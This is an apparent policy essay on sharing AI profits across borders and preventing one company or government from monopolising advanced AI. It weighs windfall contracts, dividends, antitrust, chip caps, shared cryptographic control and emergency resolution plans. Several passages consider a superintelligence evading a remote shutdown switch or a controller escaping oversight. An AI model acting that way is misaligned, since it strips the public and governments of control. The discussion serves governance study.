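Volume 2 of *The Digitalist Papers*, a collection of essays from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, contains two proposals for sharing AI wealth across borders. One would let people and governments everywhere buy shares in the companies that build AGI. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) sets out this proposal at greater length. The host government would promise not to nationalise the companies or impose confiscatory taxes on them. Data centres in foreign owners' own countries would give those owners some protection, because their governments could seize the centres as a last resort.

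Bostrom argues that this would spread ownership more widely than an American government project. If every American had an equal stake in such a project and nobody else had any, the Gini coefficient of ownership would be about 0.96. He estimates that the coefficient for worldwide share ownership is slightly lower, at 0.90 to 0.92, though both figures are extremely high. He concedes that people in poor countries would have very little influence, though their governments or charities could buy shares for them. So far the foreign buyers have been rich. Nairametrics reports that investors from the United Arab Emirates joined OpenAI's latest funding round and that a Saudi company put $3 billion into xAI.

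Owning shares may also bring little control. In Bostrom's illustration, ordinary shares carry one vote each and restricted shares carry 1,000. If founders held 1% of the company in restricted shares and the public held the other 99% in ordinary ones, the founders would have 91% of the votes. In the version with a single AGI company, governments would subsidise it, hold back its competitors and waive antitrust law, which would help create the monopoly whose profits the public was supposed to share. The government would also have given up the option of a special tax, so it couldn't use one if the shareholding turned out to be too narrow. Bostrom doesn't say that one company is better than several.

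Yelizarova proposes a global dividend, a regular payment to individuals as owners of a share in the AI economy. It would start with the poorest communities and expand. She considers funding it through public stakes in AI companies and their suppliers, contributions from businesses that replace large parts of their workforce with AI, and national taxes that governments pay into an international fund. An essay in Addis Fortune (2025) suggests a similar fund, financed by a modest levy on the profits or computing use of the largest AI and cloud companies, that would send the money to the countries that automation hurts most.

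Giving everyone a dollar a day would cost about $3 trillion a year, or 2.7% of world output. Under the Windfall Clause schedule, a single company would owe that much only if its profits reached almost 12% of world output. To cover a dollar a day for just the poorest tenth of humanity, its profits would have to reach about 2.3% of world output. Starting with the poorest is therefore the only realistic option, unless governments contribute much more than the companies do.

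### If the payer could ignore the state

The table sets out how each instrument is meant to work.

| Instrument | Who pays, and on what | When | Who receives | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | Companies that sign, on profits | Once profits pass 0.1% of world output | People everywhere, through a distributor | Contract law |
| Public wealth fund | AI companies, in shares | Once, at the start | Citizens of the host country | Company law |
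| Consumption tax | Buyers of AI services and other goods | At each sale | Residents | Tax authority |
| Tax on AI capital | Owners of AI systems, or the systems themselves | Every year in the second stage | Residents | Tax authority |
| Wealth tax | The super-rich, on their fortunes | Not specified | People below an income line | Tax authority |
| Open global investment | AI companies, through dividends and share prices | Whenever they do well | Shareholders worldwide | Company law, and data centres abroad |
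| Global dividend | Companies and governments | Regularly | Individuals, poorest first | Not settled |

None of these would reliably pay if the controller could ignore the state. The public's shares depend on courts recognising them, so a controller who can defy a tax demand can also cancel the shares. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that their contract probably can't stop a company that deliberately flouts it. Bostrom's foreign data centres come closest to solving this problem because other governments would physically hold them. He also suggests hardware that several parties could jointly switch off remotely. But the threat of losing the data centres works only while the controller needs them, and an ASI might find a way round the switch.

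Under a superintelligence monopoly, sharing the profits would depend on what the controller wanted. Forethought describes a scenario in which the first project to build AGI determines what happens next for the world and might choose to give power back. An earlier contract could still have some influence if the people in charge felt bound by it, or if the developers had built an AI that honoured it, but neither would make the contract enforceable.

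The test is also harsher than most cases these instruments would face. Suppose there is a 10% chance that some company earns windfall profits, and a 20% chance that such a company then becomes strong enough to ignore the law. The claim would pay out in the 8% of possible futures where the company is very rich but still bound by law, and fail in the 2% where it is a superintelligence monopoly.

A tax or share transfer that takes effect while the state is still stronger than the company leaves the company with less to spend on chips and lobbying, and gives the public assets that don't depend on the company's later goodwill. The Windfall Clause would instead collect most of the money late. A company would owe almost nothing until its profits reached 1% of world output, and the highest rate would apply only once they exceeded 10%, when the company would already be hardest to sue.

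### What companies and governments have adopted

By late 2026, giving the public an advance claim on AI profits had been discussed a lot, with very little binding commitment. Valenti, a self-described non-economist, writes in the post *The Intelligence Dividend* that the Windfall Clause "has mostly sat on the shelf", and no leading developer appears to have signed one.

OpenAI once had something similar. When it set up a for-profit arm in 2019, it capped the returns of its first investors at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its non-profit parent. In a 2025 restructuring, it dropped the cap and gave the non-profit ordinary shares instead, about a quarter of the company. The non-profit may end up with more or less money as a result, but the episode shows that a company can renegotiate a promise to share its profits long before it has to pay.

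The American government has so far only discussed taking stakes in AI companies. President Trump said in June that the public could become "a partner, with the companies", and Mint's *Trump's AI wealth plan* reports that industry figures were discussing stakes of 1% to 5%. In the autumn, he answered "I might" when asked whether the government would invest in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. He pointed to Intel, where the government paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9% of the company and got no board seat. International efforts are even less advanced. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) finds that AI governance has no systematic mechanism for sharing benefits with the countries that current development could leave out.

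Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may support public ownership as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their struggle to make a profit. A government that owned 5% of a company would be reluctant to let it fail. That is a reason to look closely at the terms, but a stake can be worth having even if the company offers it for selfish reasons.

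### Income without control

A person who lives on a dividend from a dominant company has an income but may have no say in whether it continues. The essay in Addis Fortune makes this objection: "Income matters, but so does agency." People whose work nobody needs can't fight back by striking, so whoever controls the company could threaten to stop paying protesters or a disobedient region.

The legal design of a claim makes some difference while the law still works. Yelizarova compares two existing dividends. Alaska usually pays each resident $1,000 to $2,000 a year from its oil fund, but the state can reduce the payment when its budget is short. Members of the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians receive $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year from casino revenue, and tribal law gives them a right to it. She also describes how Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies after the Soviet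 Union fell. Many people needed cash and sold their vouchers cheaply to brokers, which helped create the oligarchs. A claim that people can't sell would prevent this, but they also couldn't turn it into cash when they need it most.

Voting shares would answer the objection more directly. A fund with half the votes could make a company slow down, accept inspections or keep supplying its critics. But if the president appoints the managers who cast those votes, Sanders's plan would give one person influence over every leading AI company, which is close to the government monopoly the plan might otherwise prevent. Citizens could elect the managers instead, or the fund could split its votes among several independent bodies. Either arrangement would make the fund slower to act but harder to capture, and would have to be in place while the company still needed its shareholders' consent.

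## Preventing control from concentrating, and preparing for the case where it does

A public claim on AI profits is worth something only while the state is stronger than the company that owes the money. Governments could try to stay stronger by limiting what one party controls, making sure customers have other suppliers, or strengthening the institutions that a monopolist would have to overcome. All of these measures have drawbacks, and some that divide power also spread dangerous technology. Because prevention may fail, a government also needs to decide in advance what it would do about a company or agency that was pulling ahead of everyone else.

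### Competition policy aimed at control

Since the 1970s, American competition authorities have judged mergers mainly by their effect on consumers. Carvalho thinks this is reasonable when a merger cannot threaten democracy. When Sprint and T-Mobile merged in 2020, leaving three big mobile networks instead of four, the main danger was higher phone bills. But the Sherman Act of 1890, the first federal antitrust law, had a broader purpose. Senator John Sherman argued that a country that would not endure a political king should not endure "a king over the production, transportation, and sale" of necessities. Carvalho wants to revive that purpose for AI.

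Carvalho suggests that authorities measure how much of the economy one person or organisation controls, as well as its share of each market. In his example, an investor buys 51% of a company worth $100 billion. That company buys 51% of ten companies worth $10 billion each, and each of those buys 51% of ten more worth $1 billion each. The investor now controls 111 companies with a combined value of $300 billion. Carvalho puts the investment at $90 billion, which is the investor's share of that combined value.

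The investor needs even less cash, only $51 billion, if the companies buy the lower stakes with their own money. The $300 billion counts some assets twice, because a parent's value includes its stakes in its subsidiaries. Without the double counting, the investor controls businesses worth $198 billion with $51 billion. If all 111 companies are in different industries, no market has become more concentrated, so a test based on market shares would not detect a problem.

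A test of overall control could therefore stop an AI company from absorbing the economy one harmless-looking merger at a time. It would do less to restrain a company that grew by building its own factories, because there would be no merger to review and American law does not forbid a firm from becoming a monopoly by making a better product. Carvalho warns that the policy could stifle innovation if authorities used it to punish success. He expects the main obstacle to be the AI industry's spending on lobbying and lawyers, and thinks citizens may have to rely on one part of the elite opposing another.

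### Utility rules, public options and the advice to wait

Narechania and Sitaraman propose four tools against monopoly in AI: the law of networks, platforms and utilities; industrial policy; public options; and cooperative governance. The first treats a dominant supplier somewhat like a railway or an electricity company, and can regulate its prices and require it to treat customers equally. Open Markets Institute's *Envisioning and Governing AI in the Public Interest* similarly recommends rules on non-discrimination and interoperability (the ability of different companies' systems to work together).

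Price caps, interoperability requirements and non-discrimination rules would mainly block hold-up, in which a supplier exploits customers who depend on it. A price cap would stop the supplier from charging a customer almost as much as it would cost the customer to rehire the staff that AI replaced, and interoperability would make it cheaper to switch suppliers. A non-discrimination rule would forbid the supplier from giving its critics a worse product. An inspector could test this by submitting the same legal case twice, once with the AI company as the defendant and once with an invented name, and comparing the answers over many trials. But a duty to treat customers equally applies only to what a company sells. If the company kept its best model to itself, the government could give customers access only by forcing it to release a model that might be dangerous.

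Goldstein and Salib think utility regulation would be a disaster for AI. Under it, a regulator sets quality standards for a monopolist or chooses between firms that promise to meet them. This can work when everyone knows what a good product looks like, but even leading AI researchers disagree about which methods will succeed. Goldstein and Salib would rather let many companies make large bets, most of which will fail. They also point out that utility rules manage a monopoly while the other tools are mostly meant to create competition, so a government can't sensibly use all of them together.

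Goldstein and Salib are sceptical of a public option, meaning a government-run AI service competing with private ones. Private investors already put enormous sums into AI, and Meta reportedly offered engineers $100 million pay packages. A public developer would probably fall behind if it spent less, and matching private spending might only replace private investment. Washington Examiner's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* adds that a $1 billion grant does little for competition if only five firms are eligible. Goldstein and Salib do support a state-run laboratory to pursue a goal the market would neglect.

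One goal of a public model could be to keep essential services running. A model that was a year out of date could still process benefit claims if the leading company refused to serve the government. The project would also give the state its own engineers, who could judge suppliers' claims.

Cooperative governance would distribute an AI company's profits to its users. Goldstein and Salib object that the leading developers currently spend all their profits on research, so distributing any would mean cutting research. In the longer run, they prefer to use taxes and regulation to share the gains and give the public more say.

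The advice to do nothing at first about an AI monopoly is sound if a government can regulate as easily later as it can today. Narechania and Sitaraman want action sooner, partly because a company that has already consolidated its position would fight regulation harder. To accommodate both views, a legislature could pass utility rules now that take effect only if a company crosses a stated threshold. Developers could keep experimenting, and the legislature would not have to pass its first AI monopoly law over a monopolist's opposition.

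### Keeping other suppliers available

Carvalho urges democracies outside the United States to develop sovereign AI systems, which they would own and control. He compares this to Britain and France building their own nuclear weapons to be self-sufficient and have more bargaining power within their alliances. A country with its own AI would be less exposed to high prices or a foreign company's threat to withdraw its service, and could tax more of the industry.

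A national model could limit what a foreign supplier charges even if it didn't match the best foreign model, though it would be much less useful for defending a bank or an army. Carvalho doubts that countries can be sure of catching up once AGI exists. Many would also still depend on American chips. Denmark's Gefion supercomputer uses Nvidia hardware, as do projects in India and Japan. Installed chips keep working if the supplier stops selling, so a cutoff would do less immediate harm than losing a model rented by the month, but it would limit how far a country could expand its computing capacity.

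Carvalho thinks the United States would benefit too. Its allies would be less likely to drift towards China or Russia, an attack on American data centres would harm the whole alliance less, and several countries could try different approaches to AI. But American companies would lose sales and may lobby their government to discourage such projects.

Developers can create alternatives more cheaply by releasing the weights of their models. Anyone with enough chips can then run the model, and the developer can't later raise the price or cut off a customer. This helps rivals match the leader, but it helps less when progress is fast, because an open model that is a few months behind is then much less capable than the leader's.

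Release is also irreversible, because a developer can't recall the copies or stop people from removing safeguards. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023) starts from the assumption that spreading powerful AI will be at least as destabilising as the printing press, which led to civil wars and ultimately to the consolidation of the modern nation state. This precedent shows how a measure meant to disperse power could end up concentrating it, if the resulting disorder made people want a stronger ruler, although one case from a very different society isn't enough to predict what AI will do.

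### Rules on chips and data centres

LPE Project's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* divides the AI industry into four layers: chips, cloud infrastructure, models, and applications. Rules on chips and cloud infrastructure could keep the market for models competitive. A government could require cloud companies to offer computing power to independent developers on the same terms as to their own AI divisions. It could also require developers to report large chip purchases, since chips are easier to track than ideas.

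A stricter rule would cap each developer's share of the most advanced AI chips, for example at 30%. A company at that cap could do 30% of the world's AI work if its algorithms were as efficient as everyone else's, 63% if they were four times as efficient, and 87% if they were sixteen times as efficient. The cap would help to prevent a monopoly while companies were fairly close in efficiency, but it would not contain a company that had already pulled far ahead.

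Critics could reasonably reply that a cap would slow useful research and that a company could avoid it by placing its chips in countries without one. If only one country adopted a cap, its developers might also fall behind foreign rivals, who could then gain the monopoly the cap was meant to prevent. An international cap would solve this, but each country would have to verify what the others had built.

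Existing American export controls aim to restrict China's access to advanced chips. They may slow a rival government's AI programme, but they do not divide power among American developers. If they work, they widen the lead of whichever American company is ahead.

### Lotteries and local government

As a political remedy, Carvalho proposes sortition, in which some legislators and minor officials would be chosen at random from the whole population. Ancient Athens chose council members, jurors and minor officials this way, and France, Canada and Ireland have used randomly chosen assemblies to discuss particular issues.

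Suppose a legislature has 300 seats and fills 100 of them by lot. A company that can influence only the elected members would need 151 of the 200, about three-quarters, to control a majority, instead of just over half if every seat were elected. It could also try to win over the members chosen by lot, but it would not have helped select them or paid for their campaigns, and they would not face re-election.

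Although Carvalho accepts that these members would be less expert and less accountable to voters, he thinks AI will make human expertise less important in government and protecting citizens from a narrow elite more important. But inexperienced legislators might ask an AI system to explain every bill. If they all used the dominant company's model, the company could regain much of the influence that the lottery had removed. The legislators would need advice from several independent sources, some of them human.

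Myerson wants to reinforce political institutions from below. He explains why he trusts local government most clearly in a 2026 newspaper column about Russia, *Hay que exigir a Putin que restablezca la democracia local en Rusia*. He argues that democracy has been more likely to survive where it has strong roots in local politics. After the Soviet Union allowed competitive regional elections in 1990, the demand for accountability spread to higher levels of government, and the union dissolved at the end of 1991. Vladimir Putin's first steps towards authoritarian rule were to undermine local democratic institutions. After elections for regional governors ended in 2004, governors and mayors depended on the Kremlin's approval instead of their voters'.

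Putin's decision to target elected local leaders suggests that he considered them an obstacle. It also shows that a determined national ruler can remove them, so they can delay a concentration of power but not reliably prevent it. They could be useful against an AI monopoly because a mayor or governor has an office, a budget and supporters that the national government doesn't provide. Local officials who can keep water, policing and schools running without the dominant company's AI would be even more independent.

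Myerson suggests preserving the skills this requires by taxing AI and using the money to subsidise human education, especially in places that lose many jobs at once. Children there could otherwise grow up without working adults to learn from. The tax would make AI more expensive, including for small businesses that might use it to compete with large ones.

*AI Needs a Grange* (Lehrer and de Quesada Covey, 2026) uses the agrarian movement as a model for giving local communities more power over decisions about AI. The Grange was an association of American farmers that campaigned against high railway charges in the 1870s and helped win state laws that limited them. A town today can bargain in a similar way because data centres need its land, electricity and permits. It can demand jobs or lower electricity bills, but a single town has little influence over how a company uses its model, and the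 company can build elsewhere. The farmers became effective by organising across whole states.

### Many developers or one project

The policies so far mostly favour having several developers, but many people who worry about accidents and terrorism would prefer a single, closely supervised project.

A single project can pause to investigate a fault without losing ground to a domestic rival, and it can put the best safety researchers on one system. A government has only one set of model weights to protect from theft, and inspectors have only one developer to watch. When several companies race, each may cut corners because it expects the others to, and the most careless one can cause a disaster for everybody.

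Having several developers provides another kind of protection. A customer refused by one company can go to another, and researchers who object to their employer's actions can work elsewhere. Investigators can use one company's model to check a rival's for hidden flaws or secret loyalties. A single project removes these protections and gives whoever directs it the monopoly that the other policies are meant to prevent. Its founders might promise to share power once the danger has passed, but governments have often kept powers they took for an emergency.

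Suppose, for illustration, that each of five competing developers has an independent 3% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 14%. A single project with the same 3% risk looks much safer, but its controller might also escape oversight and abuse the AI. If the chance of that is above about 11%, the single project is more dangerous overall. Competition could also end in a monopoly, which raises the threshold. The threshold would be lower if the five developers made the same mistakes, because their combined risk would then be less than 14%. The more someone expects accidents and trusts governments, the more they will favour one project over many.

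A national project might not end the race either. Other countries could respond with their own projects or with sabotage, and each project would face pressure to hurry. Two national monopolies could still race dangerously while leaving people in each country with very little choice.

Competition also leaves some problems unsolved, even if it never causes a catastrophe. Acemoglu's paper *Harms of AI* argues that promoting competition may not be enough to contain the damage AI does, and that governments may need to redirect research. Gradual disempowerment is one problem that competition could make worse.

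### Measures meant to serve both aims

Some measures reduce the danger from AI without putting anyone in charge of it. Laboratories that make DNA to order can screen out requests for dangerous viruses, public health agencies can test wastewater for new diseases, and software companies can use AI to find and repair flaws before criminals exploit them. The better these defences are, the weaker the argument for restricting advanced AI to one project. They offer less protection against an AI system that acts on its own in ways nobody anticipated.

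#### Outside evaluators and disclosure

An outside evaluator who works inside a company can test its models before release. This helps safety directly, and it could also help prevent a seizure of power if the evaluator is allowed to examine more than the models' abilities. To detect a plot by a few executives, the evaluator would need to know who has access to the most capable model, what they use it for, and whether anyone can use it without leaving a record. The evaluator would also need the right to report to someone outside the company.

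If companies had to tell a regulator about their internal models, the regulator could detect when one company was far ahead in private even though the public market looked competitive. Without publishing its methods, a company could report its best internal model's results on standard tests, the amount of computing power it devotes to AI research, and the share of that research its AI systems do. Publishing this information might encourage rivals to speed up or spies to attack the leader, so the regulator would have to keep some of it secret. But information known only to the company and the government would not protect against the two acting together. Giving legislators from several parties access would reduce that risk but make leaks more likely.

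#### Shared control of one project

A joint project could keep the safety advantages of a single developer while dividing control among several governments. In one arrangement, the AI runs only if enough partners approve, which they could enforce by each holding part of a cryptographic key that the hardware requires. Suppose there are five partners, each with a 20% chance of supporting a given abuse of the AI and a 90% chance of supporting a given necessary emergency measure.

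| Approvals required | Chance that an abuse goes ahead | Chance that a needed measure goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 67% | almost 100% |
| Three of five | 6% | 99% |
| All five | 0.03% | 59% |

A majority rule does well in this example because it blocks most abuses and hardly ever blocks a necessary measure. The project could also vary the rule by decision, so that four partners must agree to expand the system but any two can shut it down. These results depend on each partner deciding independently, but allies tend to share interests and might agree to exploit countries outside the project. The host country could also seize the data centres, unless the partners had placed essential parts of them elsewhere.

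In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) apply the idea of checks and balances more broadly. They describe some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. This claim concerns how AI functions and does not depend on whether it is conscious. They recommend a federal system in which several centres of authority limit one another, instead of one regulator responsible for everything. Such a system would be hard for a monopolist to capture, but it could also be slow, and its members might disagree about which should act.

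### What existed by late 2026

Most oversight in place by late 2026 dealt with safety or consumer protection. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded third-party evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match this, according to the news agency ANI. The evaluators could help reveal a dangerous lead or misuse by insiders, but only if they can examine who uses the internal models. A company can also withdraw a pledge when it becomes inconvenient.

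On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. An external auditor might make it harder for executives to misuse a model in secret, but the accord is mainly about how companies police themselves, not how large they may become.

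A day later, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reported an investigation by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces both consumer protection and antitrust law. The FTC subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in October. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* describes the subpoenas as part of an inquiry into possible consumer protection violations. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that they seek documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The FTC also has the authority to investigate monopolies, but that is not the reported purpose of this inquiry.

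The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also belongs to the White House's new AI task force, which in Engadget's view is aimed more at American leadership in AI than at regulation. His two posts could conflict if the leading American company became too powerful, even though one official can hold both honestly. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection law the day before Engadget's report. Their suit shows the value of having enforcers who don't answer to the president, though it doesn't concern monopoly.

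The European Union has the strongest formal powers. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, require changes, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, which would be $1.8 billion for a company with $60 billion of revenue. The Act includes extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk", such as large-scale accidents. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues argue that it focuses on particular products and uses, and neglects the concentration of power further up the supply chain. A European regulator would also struggle to enforce an order against an American company if the American government took the company's side.

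| Measure | Legally binding? | What it does for safety | What it does about concentrated power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | No | Could find dangerous abilities before release | Could reveal misuse by insiders, if evaluators see access records |
| White House accord | No | Adds internal controls and an outside auditor | Little, apart from possible checks on executives |
| FTC inquiry | Yes | Investigates incidents and safeguards | Nothing directly |
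| EU AI Act | Yes | Allows inspections, orders and fines | Little, because its duties mainly concern risks from models |

The public might support stronger measures. CBS News cites a poll in which 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, and eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. These answers don't measure how many people would accept limits on the size of AI companies.

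### Warning signs

A government could prepare for failure by agreeing on warning signs before it knows which company or agency they will apply to. The thresholds in this table are illustrative and untested.

| Warning sign | How an agency could measure it | Illustrative threshold | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A widening gap between internal and public models | Run the same tests on both | The internal model is six months ahead at the recent rate of progress | Inspect who uses it and for what |
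| One actor's growing share of compute | Chip sales, electricity use and site visits | 30% of advanced AI chips | Review further purchases |
| State dependence on one supplier | Practise switching to another | An essential service needs more than 30 days to switch | Pay for a second supplier |

The threshold for internal models is measured in months because the same difference in test scores might mean a great deal on one test and very little on another. It would still become less reliable if progress accelerated, since a company might then make what used to be six months of progress in only a few weeks. An agency that tested the models once a year could miss the whole change.

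A dispute between Anthropic and the American military illustrates how a state can depend on an AI supplier. In the March 2026 Persuasion interview *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, Ball explained that Anthropic had a contract to supply its model Claude for classified work, with restrictions on its use for mass domestic surveillance and for weapons that kill without human intervention. After failing to renegotiate these terms, the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) cancelled the contract and designated Claude a risk to its supply chain. This shows that a government with alternative suppliers can act harshly against one of them. If Anthropic had been the only possible supplier, the military would have had to accept its terms, do without the model, or seize it.

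The case also complicates the usual worry about a company dictating to the state, because the restrictions were on surveillance and autonomous weapons. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* warns that military AI could follow unlawful orders that human soldiers might refuse. An agency should therefore look for a loss of independence on either side, since a government that can force every supplier to drop its limits may be as worrying as a supplier that can impose any limits it likes.

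Warning signs will sometimes be wrong. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a monopoly is forming, and a warning sign appears in 90% of years when one is forming and 5% of years when none is. When the sign appears, the chance that a monopoly is forming is 15%. If the agency waits for two independent signs with the same error rates, that chance rises to 77%, but the agency misses 19% of real cases instead of 10%. It therefore makes sense to respond to one sign with an inspection and save drastic measures for when several appear. In practice, the signs would not be independent, since a company that buys many chips is also likely to develop a better model.

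### An agency with powers agreed in advance

One agency should collect this information, because a competition authority, a finance ministry and a security service may each see only part of the problem. It would need engineers who can test models, access to companies' records, and the right to inspect both government and private AI projects. To keep the agency independent, a legislature could give it a fixed budget and make its director hard to dismiss. Separate bodies should decide whether to use the strongest powers, because the agency could otherwise be used to create a monopoly.

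Banking offers a model for such powers. After the 2008 financial crisis, the United States required its largest banks to write resolution plans, which explain how they could fail without bringing down the economy. If regulators find a plan inadequate, they can eventually restrict the bank's growth or make it sell parts of its business. When an ordinary bank fails, the authorities often take it over on a Friday and reopen it on Monday under new management, so people can still use their accounts. An AI company could write a similar plan in case it loses control of its business.

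| Part of a bank's plan | Equivalent for an AI company | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| List the services that customers can't do without | List the hospitals, ministries and armed forces that rely on its models | Many firms may depend on the models through other companies' products |
| Act when the bank is failing | Act when several warning signs appear | A failing bank is weak, but an AI company would be at its strongest |
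| Replace the managers over a weekend | Take over the data centres and access to the models | Copies may run elsewhere, and an ASI might not obey the new managers |
| Keep accounts open through a temporary bank | Keep essential AI services running under a temporary operator | The state gains control of the most capable AI |
| Sell the business to other banks | Give several rivals a copy of the model | Every copy could be dangerous |

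The most serious difference is timing. A failing bank needs the government's help and usually has to cooperate. An AI company would have money, public admirers and perhaps the support of the armed forces, and it would insist that nothing was wrong. The authorities would have to intervene in a healthy business because of what it might do later, so the law would need to state clearly what evidence would justify intervening.

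Even in banking, governments do not always follow their plans. When Credit Suisse was close to collapse in March 2023, the Swiss authorities had a resolution plan for it but instead arranged a takeover by UBS, the country's other giant bank. The takeover avoided a disorderly failure but left Switzerland with one giant bank. In a crisis at an AI company, the easiest buyer could likewise be its largest competitor, so a plan should rule out that buyer in advance.

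Preparing for concentration can also favour large companies. The Washington Examiner article argues that post-crisis banking rules entrenched the big banks, which could afford compliance departments, while smaller ones disappeared or sold themselves. An AI resolution plan should therefore apply only to companies near the illustrative thresholds.

Speed matters more here than in most areas of law. If a leader's capability doubles every month while its rivals stand still, its advantage grows eightfold during a three-month court case. The agency could have the power to immediately freeze chip purchases or preserve access records. A judge would review the order within days, and it would expire after a month unless the legislature renewed it. Taking over a company should require approval from both a court and a legislature, which could agree on the procedure in advance.

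These powers would be of little use if the government couldn't function without the company it was trying to restrain. Ministries should therefore practise working without their main AI supplier, perhaps by running the tax office, hospitals and military communications without it for a week each year. These exercises would cost money and cause some delays, but they would show officials which services would stop if the supplier refused to cooperate.
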